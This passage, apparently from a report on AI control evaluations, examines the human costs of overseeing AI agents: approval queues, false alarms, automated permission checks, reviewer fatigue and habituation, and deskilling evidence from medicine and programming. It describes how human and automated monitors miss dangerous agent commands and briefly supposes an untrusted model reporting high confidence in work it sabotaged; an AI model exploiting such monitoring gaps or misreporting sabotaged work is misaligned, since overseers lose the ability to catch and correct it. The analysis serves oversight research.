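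False alarms therefore delay work by more than the time it takes to dismiss them. If the eleventh item each hour is a false alarm, it takes the reviewer five minutes but adds 30 minutes to the average wait for everything else. For a task that needs four approvals, one after another, the total delay rises from two hours to four. The usefulness score would stay the same as long as no task ran out of time.

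The exact waiting times depend on the assumptions. If every review took exactly five minutes, the average delay would be 17.5 minutes with ten arrivals an hour and 32.5 minutes with 11, so more predictable reviews would cut the delay almost in half. The formula also assumes that items keep arriving however long the queue gets. An agent that stops until someone approves its request can't send another, so a team with five such agents never has more than five requests in the queue. In that case, slow approvals also reduce the amount of work the agents do.

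With 11 arrivals an hour, adding a second reviewer to the same queue would reduce the average time from 60 minutes to just over six, but each reviewer would then be idle more than half the time. An organisation that wants fast approvals therefore has to pay reviewers for time when they have nothing to review.

A developer can work on another task while waiting, so the speed-up formula should count only the waiting time that the developer can't use. Even if developers could use all of their waiting time, GDPval's ceiling for GPT-5 would still be 3.7, because review accounts for nearly all of the time. Switching between tasks also takes effort, because the developer has to remember what each agent was doing.

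### The cost of automatic checks

Replacing the human reviewer with software can shorten the queue, but the software takes time and money to run. Lijo compared two ways of producing the financial briefs. In one, a cheaper AI model (Claude Haiku 5.5) wrote the draft and a stronger one (Claude Sonnet 5.5) checked it. In the other, the stronger model wrote the brief alone. Neither method produced errors in 20 briefs, but the one with a reviewer cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long.

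The reviewer had looked up every figure in all 20 drafts and found nothing to correct. If a usefulness score counted each correct brief as a solved task, both versions would have solved 20 out of 20, and the ratio between them would be 1. The drafting model made no errors on this task, so the reviewer had no chance to be useful. On harder work, catching a few errors might easily make automatic review worthwhile. A company also wouldn't know beforehand that the drafts were correct.

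Adding hardware to save time can be expensive. Zeinali and colleagues ran one AI model on a single processor and then on eight of the same kind. The eight processors cut the average time per task by only 22% and used more than three times the energy, while the value of the work was nearly the same. The speedup was small partly because an agent takes many of its steps one after another, so extra processors can't do them at the same time.

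Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask for the user's approval before every file change or command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, this meant that users couldn't start a large task and walk away. In auto mode, a separate automatic check examines each action, lets safe ones proceed and blocks risky ones. Anthropic warned that the check might slightly increase costs and latency.

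In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that, among business customers who had adopted it, auto mode users shipped about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed code changes. On several plans, Anthropic now pays for the extra computing instead of charging users for it. Its case for making auto mode the default also relied on safety, including a test of how well human reviewers caught dangerous commands.

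If approval prompts caused the whole difference, they would have been reducing users' output by a fifth (1 − 1 ÷ 1.25). But the comparison was not randomised. People who turn on auto mode may already use agents more, or have work that agents do well, so they might have shipped more changes even with the prompts. A count of code changes also shows little about their size or quality. Anthropic could measure the prompts' effect by assigning them to some users at random and auditing the finished work of both groups.

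## What does monitoring demand of the people who review?

Reviewers spend most of their time on false alarms because harmful actions are rare. Suppose a company's coding agents take 10,000 actions a day, one of which is harmful, and an automatic check wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. Reviewers then get about 100 false alarms a day and at most one real one. If each alarm takes three minutes to review, that is about five hours of work a day.

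### Five hours of false alarms

A check can be good at spotting harm and still produce mostly false alarms. If the check in this example catches 90% of harmful actions, the chance that any given alarm is real is:

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 100) = 0.9%

A check that caught every harmful action would raise the share of alarms that are real to only 1%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to about one in 12. Reviewers would then get about 11 alarms a day and finish in just over half an hour. If there were only one harmful action a year, the original check would produce about 36,500 false alarms for that action, and reviewers would spend more than 1,800 hours on them.

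None of this has to affect the usefulness score, because the tasks still get solved once the reviewer dismisses the alarms. A reviewer who dismissed every alarm without reading it would be correct about 99 times in 100, and the score might even rise, because that reviewer would never block honest work by mistake.

The number of false alarms also depends on who is judging. *Oversight Has a Capacity* used three AI personas in place of human reviewers to label 125 agent actions, many chosen to be difficult. The pragmatic persona labelled 87 actions safe, and the cautious one only 45. Human reviewers may not differ by as much, but two companies with the same check could easily report different false-alarm rates.

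### Approval as a habit

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts and reject 39% of the plans it proposes, according to figures that Anthropic published in August 2026. The high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if that share of requests were harmless. Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for routine commands. The plan rejections show that the same people are willing to say no, although the two rates aren't directly comparable, since a user may reject a plan because it is clumsy rather than dangerous. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission prompts switched off.

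Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers to find out whether people would notice a real danger. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, though approving it did no harm. Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it. The share who did was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

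Anthropic was testing its own product, and it used the results to justify making the automated check the default. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose files were at risk. But they knew someone was evaluating them, though not on what, which might have made them more careful than usual. With so many people, the 95% interval around 13.6% runs only from about 11.5% to 15.7%, so chance is not a serious worry.

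Fatigue can explain only a small part of this result, because about five in six testers missed the command even early in a session. The later fall may partly reflect differences between people, since those who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

Reviewers of AI-written code also seem to become more lenient with practice. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten code changes by AI agents in open-source projects. Between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share of reviews in which they asked for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. They also wrote 22% fewer comments per review in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first.

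These reviewers were probably not just becoming more lenient in general, since approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over roughly the same months. But the agents were updated during that time, and Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality. They argue that the drop in comments points to habit, because a reviewer who had merely gained confidence in the agents would still inspect the code just as closely. This evidence is suggestive at best, since better code would also give reviewers less to comment on.

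The median time between the submission of a change and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Yu and colleagues think the changes were mostly waiting in a longer queue, so the increase may not mean that reviewers took more care. Mitchell and colleagues recommend watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or that don't get longer as the agent's work becomes more complex. Detecting either sign requires a record of how long the reviewer spent reading. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* uses the term "oversight saturation" for agents outpacing the people who review them, and warns that it can begin long before anything visibly fails.

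### Rare things are easy to miss

People miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Wolfe and colleagues showed this in 2005 with a visual search task, in which people look for a target among other objects. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when half of the trials contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. In the example above, about 1% of alarms are real.

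Training and experience don't remove the low-prevalence effect, the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence that it affects radiologists and airport security staff, and that drivers are more likely to miss road hazards when they are rare. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, put the share of real targets in cancer screening and baggage checks at well below 1%.

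An arrangement that relies on a person to confirm each alarm can be much less safe than its automatic check. A harmful action is stopped only if the check flags it and the reviewer then blocks it:

share stopped = share the check flags × share of those the reviewer blocks

If the check flags 90% of harmful actions and the reviewer misses 7% of those, together they stop about 84%. If the reviewer misses 30%, they stop 63%. With reviewers like Anthropic's testers, who blocked 13.6%, they would stop only 12%. These results are only illustrations, because the miss rates come from other tasks, and judging a command is different from finding a shape in a picture. But they show that a control evaluation can greatly overstate safety if it assumes a perfect reviewer.

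Psychologists have several explanations for why people miss rare targets. One is that people who rarely see a target need stronger evidence before they report one. Another is that their attention drifts. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and attributed most misses of rare targets to wandering attention.

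A third explanation is that people give up too soon, and in many experiments they search for less time when targets are rare. However, in *No stone unturned*, participants who rotated virtual cubes to find a letter T missed more targets at 10% prevalence than at 50%, but there was no evidence that they spent less time on target-absent searches at the lower prevalence. A reviewer may therefore miss more when targets are rare, even while spending just as long on each alarm.

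People's tendency to miss rare targets is hard to reduce. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe's group tried, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that raised detection of rare targets was adding bursts of trials with frequent targets and telling people how they had done. It also made people report more targets that weren't there.

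A company could try something similar with planted errors. Ten planted alarms a day would raise the share of alarms that need blocking from about 1% to about 10% and add half an hour of work. But untrained people can still miss 40% of targets when targets are that common, and reviewers who became more willing to block would probably also block more honest work, which would lower the usefulness score.

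Hospitals have a related problem with prescribing software that warns doctors about drug interactions. Doctors override many of these warnings, often with good reason, since a warning that is correct in general may not matter for a particular patient. A high override rate, like a 97% approval rate, is therefore ambiguous until someone checks the individual decisions.

### How more review can catch less

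A person who tires can catch fewer problems when sent more cases. Most of the mathematical work on this comes from learning to defer, a branch of machine learning that studies which cases an AI should decide itself and which it should pass to a person. Researchers in the field have usually assumed that the person is equally accurate all day.

Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, dropped that assumption in a method they call FALCON. Their simulated person improves briefly while warming up, and then gets worse as cases accumulate:

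accuracy = lowest + (highest − lowest) ÷ (1 + e^[*k* × (*n* − *m*)])

Here *n* is the number of cases the person has handled, *m* is the number at which accuracy has fallen halfway from its highest to its lowest value, and *k* sets how steep the fall is. With a highest accuracy of 95%, a lowest of 50%, *k* = 0.09 and *m* = 50, the person is right about 92% of the time after 20 cases, 73% after 50 and 53% after 80. Cases that the AI handles don't tire the person, but each case sent to the person makes them slightly less reliable on later ones.

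Sharing the cases between person and AI gave better results than leaving them all to either one when the simulated people tired, but not when they stayed accurate throughout. FALCON also outperformed methods that ignored fatigue. The researchers compared their fatigue curves with one set of real measurements, in which people reading mammograms saw their rate of correct recalls fall from 78% to 66% over 100 readings without a break. All the other reviewers were simulated, and every case tired them equally, which is unlikely to be true of real reviewers.

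*Oversight Has a Capacity* applies the idea to AI agents, with a simpler model of the reviewer. In one version, the reviewer makes no mistakes for the first 25 actions, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further action, down to a minimum of 20%. Suppose this reviewer is responsible for 100 actions, including 20 harmful ones spread evenly through the day. The table shows what happens if an automatic check sends the reviewer the 25 most suspicious actions, the 50 most suspicious, or all 100.

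| Actions sent to the reviewer | Harmful actions among them | Average share the reviewer catches | Harmful actions caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 12 | 100% | 12 |
| 50 | 18 | 87% | 15.7 |
| 100 | 20 | 56% | 11.1 |

Sending the reviewer all 100 actions catches fewer harmful ones than sending 25. The last 50 include only two of the 20 harmful actions, but they tire the reviewer so much that many of the other 18 get through. The paper's own simulation, which used the 125 labelled actions, had a similar result. With this reviewer, 42% of dangerous actions got through when the check sent 64% of actions for review, and 57% got through when it sent everything.

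This result depends on the order of the work. If the reviewer could start with the most suspicious actions, the extra 50 would come last and would not affect the review of the others. That is possible with a batch of finished code changes, but an agent that stops for permission needs an answer before it can continue. The result also follows from the assumed decline in reliability, as the paper acknowledges. A company could slow that decline by giving reviewers breaks or dividing the work among several people. The assumed reviewer also starts out perfect, whereas Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands from the beginning.

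Real fatigue is also less regular than these curves. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, note that a radiologist may get worse over the morning and recover after lunch, so their method estimates a person's current reliability from their recent record. They cite a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity, the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared, fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. Lower specificity means more false alarms, not more missed cancers, so tired reviewers don't always approve too much. A tired reviewer who blocked too much would at least lower the usefulness score, and someone might notice the drop.

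To use a reviewer's recent record, somebody has to know which decisions were right, and that can take a long time to find out when the work is code. Mou and colleagues also tested their method only with simulated people, although they took some of the patterns of decline from real people.

### Comparing systems by how much review they need

Two AI systems can be equally accurate but need very different amounts of review. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested 16 systems on 750 questions about patients' medical records, such as whether someone in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each system gave an answer and stated how confident it was. Answers below a confidence threshold would go to a person, and the rest would be accepted without review. The reliability of the whole arrangement is then:

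reliability = (share accepted × accuracy of accepted answers) + (share reviewed × accuracy of reviewers)

Without human review, GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 72.5%. To show with statistical confidence that the model and its reviewers together were at least 76% reliable, people would have to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's answers but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. Over 1,000 cases, GPT-5.4 would require 96 more reviews, or 24 hours of work if each takes 15 minutes. Sonnet 5 would need fewer reviews because its stated confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones.

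But comparing systems at a single reliability target can mislead. Qwen-3.7-Plus needed review for 61.9% of its answers and MiniMax-M3 for 33.9%, even though the two were equally accurate and Qwen's confidence was more informative. Qwen had no usable threshold close to the target, so its setup was more reliable than necessary and required more review. Chatrath and colleagues therefore recommend comparing systems over a range of targets.

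No reviewers took part in the study. The researchers assumed that people would get 90% of the cases right, however many they had to review. For a target of 85%, every system would need people to review more than 90% of its answers, and constant accuracy is hardest to believe at that workload. The researchers also calculated how far reviewers' accuracy could fall before an arrangement missed its target. At the 76% target, Sonnet 5's arrangement would still pass if reviewers were right 68% of the time, but GPT-5.4's, which gives reviewers more to do, would need them to be right about 80% of the time.

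Control researchers could use the same calculation, but they would need a different way to choose cases for review, because an untrusted model might report high confidence in work it had sabotaged.

### Work that no alarm counts

Reviewers do more than answer alarms. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and identified four kinds of oversight work. Developers set limits and instructions before the agent starts, plan the task with it, watch it while it runs, and review what it has produced. A company that logged only approvals would miss most of the setup and planning.

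The developers aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight. Some found agent-written code hard to review and treated passing tests as a guarantee that it was correct. This shortcut saves a lot of time, but METR's maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the automatic tests. All 17 developers used agents regularly, and 12 of them worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Less experienced developers may take different shortcuts, or take shortcuts without realizing it.

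There is also some evidence that this work is tiring. Boston Consulting Group surveyed 1,488 full-time US workers for a Harvard Business Review article on "brain fry". Rogelberg (2026), in *‘AI brain fry’ is real*, reports that workers whose use of AI required a lot of oversight put in 14% more mental effort than others, and had 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports that the workers most at risk of brain fry used several AI tools or oversaw several agents.

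The workers rated themselves, and the survey can't show that oversight caused their fatigue. People with demanding jobs may be given more AI to oversee, and people who are already exhausted may find any oversight harder. A figure such as 14% from a rating scale is hard to interpret, for the same reasons as with NASA-TLX. Boston Consulting Group advises companies on adopting AI, so it has a commercial interest in problems that better management can solve.

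Workers in the survey who used AI to replace routine tasks reported less burnout, and the survey did not find that AI tires people in general. This fits the idea that the strain comes from oversight rather than from AI itself. However, burnout differs from mental fatigue, since someone can enjoy a job and still be unable to concentrate by the end of the day.

### Can software do most of the checking?

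It seems reasonable to let software do the checking if it catches 89% of dangerous commands and people catch 13.6%. Software doesn't get bored, and in Anthropic's experiment its performance stayed the same however long the session lasted. The automated check blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers blocked only six that it allowed.

The testers would also have added little as a second check after the software. The software missed 116 commands, and the testers caught six of them, or about 5%. If the two had made their mistakes independently, the testers would have caught about 16. The commands that the software missed seem to have been harder for people too, so adding a person to an automatic check may help less than their separate results suggest.

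Records of agents' work often contain evidence of errors that software could look for. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used an AI model to analyse 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A separate automatic reader could in principle use that evidence, and could read every line of every record, which no person has time to do. But the AI model that analysed the runs knew they had failed, while a reader during the run would have to find the evidence without knowing that. The errors were also ordinary ones that nobody had tried to hide.

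An automatic check that acts alone removes the reviewer's five hours of work, but in the opening example its false alarms would block about 100 harmless actions a day. The usefulness score would reflect any tasks lost as a result, whereas it leaves out the time a reviewer spends on false alarms.

Some harmful actions would also get through. With one harmful action a day and a check that misses 11% of them, one would succeed about every nine days. This may be acceptable if the harm is a deleted file the company can restore, but not if it is a leak of customers' data. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to the systems customers depend on.

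Software could therefore check most actions and leave people the few that matter more. Bainbridge's warning applies here, since those few would include the cases that nobody had worked out how to automate. But reviewers would have more time for each one. The five hours that 100 alarms take would allow half an hour for each of ten important changes. Claude Code's users already seem more willing to question a plan than a single command, although users who reject a clumsy plan might still approve a dangerous one.

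## Does supervising AI weaken the skills that supervision needs?

Leaving people only the most important decisions works if they stay good at making them. Bainbridge argued that automation makes this harder because it takes away the everyday practice that would prepare operators for a breakdown.

### Practice and its loss

When experienced operators change a plant's output by hand, they make few adjustments and the output moves smoothly to its new level, while inexperienced operators overshoot the target, correct too far and overshoot again. Bainbridge pointed out that a once-experienced operator who has spent a long time monitoring an automatic system may now be inexperienced. After taking over, they may not be able to tell whether a strange reading comes from a fault or from their own clumsy corrections. They also usually have to take over when something has gone wrong and the job needs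 more skill than normal.

Knowledge also becomes harder to recall when people rarely use it. Bainbridge argued that operators come to understand a plant by trying things and seeing what happens, and that classroom teaching can't replace this. She reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations of operators wouldn't have the same skills. At one plant she knew of, managers had to be present on the night shift to stop the operators from switching the process to manual.

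A developer who reviews an agent's code gets more practice than an operator who watches dials, because reviewing involves reading code. But reviewing involves little writing, and perhaps little debugging if the agent fixes its own errors. Some of the developer's skills might therefore fade while others remain.

A decline in unaided performance can have three causes. A developer may lose a skill through disuse, which is deskilling in the strict sense. A newcomer may never acquire the skill, because the agent did the work that would have taught it. An expert may still have the skill but not use it, perhaps because the agent is usually right. Refresher practice could restore a lost skill, but a newcomer needs training and a complacent expert needs a reason to check the agent's work more carefully.

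### Doctors who used AI to find polyps

The best-known evidence that professionals lose skills comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such software, comparing colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that the 19 doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 colonoscopies before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 afterwards (22.4%), a drop of six percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

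The doctors were experienced. Two of the researchers told The Hospitalist that each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and that the rate fell at several centres and for most of the doctors.

However, the study was observational, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises the published criticisms. The earlier and later patients differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find, and the researchers didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. Two other measures, the number of adenomas per colonoscopy and the detection of advanced growths, did not fall significantly. Both would be expected to fall if the doctors had become worse at looking, although advanced growths are uncommon enough that a study of this size could easily miss a change in their detection.

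The doctors may also have been busier in the later period. The study covers 1,382 colonoscopies from that period, 734 of them done with AI, compared with 795 from the earlier one. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* against concluding that AI alone caused the decline.

The AI-assisted colonoscopies give another reason for doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, a lower rate than they had achieved without AI a few months earlier, according to Healthcare in Europe's *Using AI support makes endoscopists lose skills, study finds*. Either the doctors had become so much worse that AI couldn't make up for it, or something else had changed, such as the patients.

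*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial at three Norwegian clinics in which doctors used AI for a while and then stopped. Thirteen doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies. The table shows how often they found a polyp at least 5 mm across.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
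| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group of doctors did significantly worse after using AI than before. The less experienced doctors seem to have improved, but the gain almost disappears once the analysis adjusts for differences between patients.

For the experienced doctors, the 95% interval for the odds ratio is 0.76 to 1.12, where 1 means no change. The lower end would mean a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, so the trial can't rule out a loss almost as large as the one in Poland. These doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, which suggests they may not have relied on it enough to lose any skill.

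Pedersen and colleagues offer another explanation for the different results. The Polish doctors were still using AI with some patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. If the decline goes away once doctors stop using AI, they probably still had the skill but weren't fully using it. Pedersen and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance when they had AI. They also discuss *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, a three-year study at one centre that found no decline in unaided detection. But doctors can improve for other reasons over three years, which could hide a loss of skill.

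### Programmers who learned with AI

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks with Trio, a Python library none had used before, and randomly chose half to have a chat assistant based on GPT-4o. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for the tasks and then took a quiz without AI.

The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, or about 15 percentage points, a statistically significant difference. Anthropic, which ran the study, gives the averages as 50% and 67%. The AI group also finished about two minutes sooner, but that could be due to chance. The gap in scores was widest on debugging questions. One likely reason is that people without AI ran into more errors (a median of three, compared with one for the AI group) and had to fix them themselves.

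How participants used the assistant may have mattered a great deal. Four who had it write all the code averaged 39% on the quiz, while seven who asked only about concepts averaged 65%. Two who had it write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result averaged 86%. But these groups are tiny and participants chose their own approach, so those most eager to learn may have asked more questions.

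The quiz tested participants on a library they had no reason to remember, right after they used it. It doesn't show how a year of supervising agents would affect an experienced developer's skills. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further, because people no longer have to work out what to ask, but they didn't test this.

*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) found a similar effect among 55 students. Right after the session, students who had worked without AI scored 0.53 on a retention quiz, compared with 0.41 for those who had used it. In the same period, 85% of the students without AI could accurately recall a line of code, compared with 48% of those with AI. The students without AI still scored higher on a later test. They had also worked nearly twice as long on one task, so they may have remembered more because they spent more time with the code.

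Other experiments have had mixed results on whether AI harms learning. In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, Aysa Fan (2026) reviews several in which people later worked without AI. Barcaui (2025) found that students who had studied with a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later. By contrast, Contractor and Reyes (2026) found that students who'd had an assistant scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a supervised test without it, and most of the gain was still there a week later. The gain came mainly from students who had asked the assistant to explain things.

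The design of the tool may explain some of the disagreement. In a trial with about a thousand high-school students, Bastani and colleagues (2025) found that access to GPT-4 lowered scores on later unaided maths tests by 17%. A version that gave hints instead of solutions had no detectable effect. A coding agent that delivers finished work is closer to the version that gave solutions.

Some effects appear too quickly to be a loss of skill. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), participants solved 11 fraction problems with or without GPT-5, and then three more without it. Those who had GPT-5's help did worse on the last three and were less persistent. They had taken a fractions pretest and are unlikely to have forgotten the method over 11 problems, so they had probably become less willing to try.

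### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

These experiments measured the effects of using AI for help, not of supervising an agent for months. Mitchell and colleagues make the stronger claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that agents produce more material than a person can follow, so reviewers take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan says. In their view, reviewers who do less of the thinking lose the knowledge and judgement needed to catch errors.

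Mitchell and colleagues also describe how training could make the problem worse. If a company treats users' approvals as a sign of good work and trains its model on them, careless approvals would reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would give reviewers even less reason to think.

The paper's direct evidence about people who supervise agents is mainly interviews and self-reports, including some from experienced developers who felt distant from the code they had to review. Its evidence of lasting harm to people's abilities comes from research into other tools, such as chatbots and older automation, and from brain recordings of people who wrote essays with a language model. It describes no study that tested developers' unaided skill before and after months of supervising agents.

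The word "degrades" also covers problems that develop at different speeds. A tired reviewer can recover after a break, but one who has lost a skill has to rebuild it through practice. There is fairly good evidence that reviewers become less attentive, but much weaker evidence that they lose skill, although the claim is plausible.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for people to judge, whereas an agent takes actions for people to authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for people to keep up. These are good reasons to expect adapting to be difficult, but they don't show that people will fail.

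Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies including regular work without AI and rotation between assisted and unassisted tasks. Bainbridge similarly suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period each shift. If managers found that laughable, she wrote, they would have to provide simulator practice. But simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so she recommended using them to teach general strategies.

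### Why the usual measures miss it

Skills fade over months, but a NASA-TLX form covers workload in a single session. Appelt and Glauben found that developers reported much less workload with an agent, but they could only raise the possibility of skill erosion, not measure it. A developer could correctly answer every situation-awareness probe about an agent's work without being able to do that work unaided. A usefulness score would not change if reviewers lost their programming skills but kept approving good work.

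Deskilling can make AI look more useful. The clinicians in *From Tool to Teammate* diagnosed 75% of cases correctly alone and 85% with AI, so the ratio of assisted to unaided accuracy was 1.13. If their unaided accuracy fell to 65% and they still got 85% right with AI, the ratio would rise to 1.31. Estimates of time saved have the same problem, because a person who has become slower at working without AI appears to save more time with it.

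Some longer studies don't measure skill directly. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed professional engineers twice, six months apart, but the 95 who answered both times reported only their own perceptions. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) infers skill erosion from three rounds of questions about people's confidence and AI use. But confidence is weak evidence of skill, as it was for the reviewers who confidently missed hidden defects. Companies also have records of millions of AI conversations, but Fan points out that these show what people do with AI, not what they could do without it.

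### A test that would show it

To detect deskilling, researchers would have to test how well people work without AI, randomly assign them to different amounts of AI use, and repeat the test some months later. For example, half of a group of developers could use agents for all their work, while the other half worked without AI two days a week. A bigger difference in AI use between the groups would make an effect easier to see, but METR's trial lost developers who refused to do half their work without AI.

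In each test, developers would work without AI to fix a fault in unfamiliar code and then review saved code changes, some containing planted errors. Using saved changes would prevent improvements in the agents from affecting the results. Researchers would need two equally hard versions of the test, with half the developers starting on each, so nobody saw the same errors twice. They would also have to check that nobody used AI. In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% did so in another, despite a warning.

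The table gives invented results for the share of planted errors that developers find.

| Developers | At the start | After six months | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced, agents every day | 60% | 52% | −8 |
| Experienced, two days a week without AI | 60% | 62% | +2 |
| New, agents every day | 30% | 38% | +8 |
| New, two days a week without AI | 30% | 50% | +20 |

The effect of full-time agent use is the difference between the two changes, which is −10 points for experienced developers and −12 for new ones. The new developers who used agents every day improved less than half as much as the others. Because they still improved, researchers would have missed the problem without a comparison group.

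The researchers could then offer a bonus for every error found in another set of changes. If the experienced developers who used agents daily caught up with the others, they probably still had the skill and hadn't been using it. If they caught up only after several weeks of unaided work, they had probably lost the skill and regained it.

A standard formula gives the approximate number of people needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect:

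people per group = 15.7 × (1 − *r*²) ÷ *d*²

Here *d* is the effect size in standard deviations and *r* is the correlation between people's scores on the two tests. If *r* is 0.7, an effect of 0.4 requires 50 people per group and an effect of 0.2 requires 200. Fan treats 0.4 as typical of existing trials but recommends planning for effects of 0.1 to 0.2, because effects in ordinary use are likely to be smaller. Studying experienced and new developers separately would double the total, and more people would have to be recruited to allow for dropouts. One company might struggle to run such a trial, but several could run it together.

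### Do the skills still matter if software checks better?

A company might reply that it doesn't need skilled reviewers if software can do the checking. Anthropic's automated check blocked far more of the dangerous commands than its human testers did, and there is little point in preserving a skill that people never had much of. Shen and Tamkin likewise expect that remembering the exact syntax of functions will matter less as AI writes more code. Bainbridge's paper also gives the reply some support, because more practice wouldn't solve the problem it describes. If a company automates a decision because human judgement isn't good enough, she argued, a person who has to check the computer's decision has an impossible task.

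The reply fails when the company has to find out whether the check works. Anthropic could measure how well its check worked only because it already knew which commands were dangerous. Someone has to judge which commands are dangerous, and recognise new kinds of failure that the check wasn't designed for. Bainbridge asked who would notice if an alarm system stopped working properly. A second automated check might detect the first one's failures, but if both rely on similar AI models, they could miss the same ones.

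Software also can't fully replace people in deciding what the work should achieve. An agent might write code that passes every check but solves the wrong problem, and a reviewer who doesn't understand the code may not notice.

Only some developers need to keep these skills, since a company could rely on a small group of specialists who regularly write and debug code by hand. It would still need to train new specialists, though, and Shen and Tamkin's results suggest that beginners learn less when they delegate their work to AI. The company would therefore have to pay some new developers to do work themselves that an agent could do faster. Bainbridge thought that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators would rarely have to step in.

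## Should control evaluations report human costs?

Reviewers' time, waiting and training all cost a company money, and a usefulness score captures very little of that cost. Control researchers could also report these costs, but there are good reasons to keep the score simple.

### The case for the simple score

Automatic tests are cheap enough to run on every new model. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran AI agents 21,730 times, using nine models and nine benchmarks, for about $40,000, or less than $2 a run. They cut the time an evaluation takes from weeks to hours by using hundreds of virtual machines at once. METR paid developers $150 an hour in its first trial, so $40,000 would have bought about 267 hours of their work.

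Human studies can also be out of date before they finish. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 researchers who had run experiments on how AI affects people's performance. One had planned a study around a publicly available model, but an update made it refuse more requests and the earlier version was no longer available. Another said that testing a different model would require recruiting new participants, whereas anyone can rerun a benchmark. People's habits change too. In METR's second trial, one developer completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI.

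Automatic tests have some of the same problems, though they are inexpensive to rerun. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replaced a model without notice and kept its name.

Spending money on human measurements also leaves less for test tasks. *DepthBenchCAD* (2026), which examined AI-written programs for computer-aided design, found that under a fixed budget, checking each program more thoroughly could make comparisons between models less reliable because it left less money for other tasks and repeated attempts. A control researcher who paid people to review 50 tasks instead of running 1,000 automatically might learn less about both arrangements.

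Researchers can also account for reviewers' time without putting a price on it, by giving every arrangement the same allowance of human review. *PairAudit* (2026) compares methods of choosing which of a classifier's decisions people should review. On one network-traffic dataset, its method produced about 328 net corrections on average, compared with 225 for a simpler method with the same allowance. In its experiments, Redwood similarly treats trusted human labour as a limit.

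A limit on reviews describes some workplaces fairly well. A company that employs two full-time reviewers pays them the same whether they get ten items or 60. Until their day is full, an extra review costs the company almost nothing, so the company should choose whichever safe arrangement solves more tasks.

### A lower score at a lower cost
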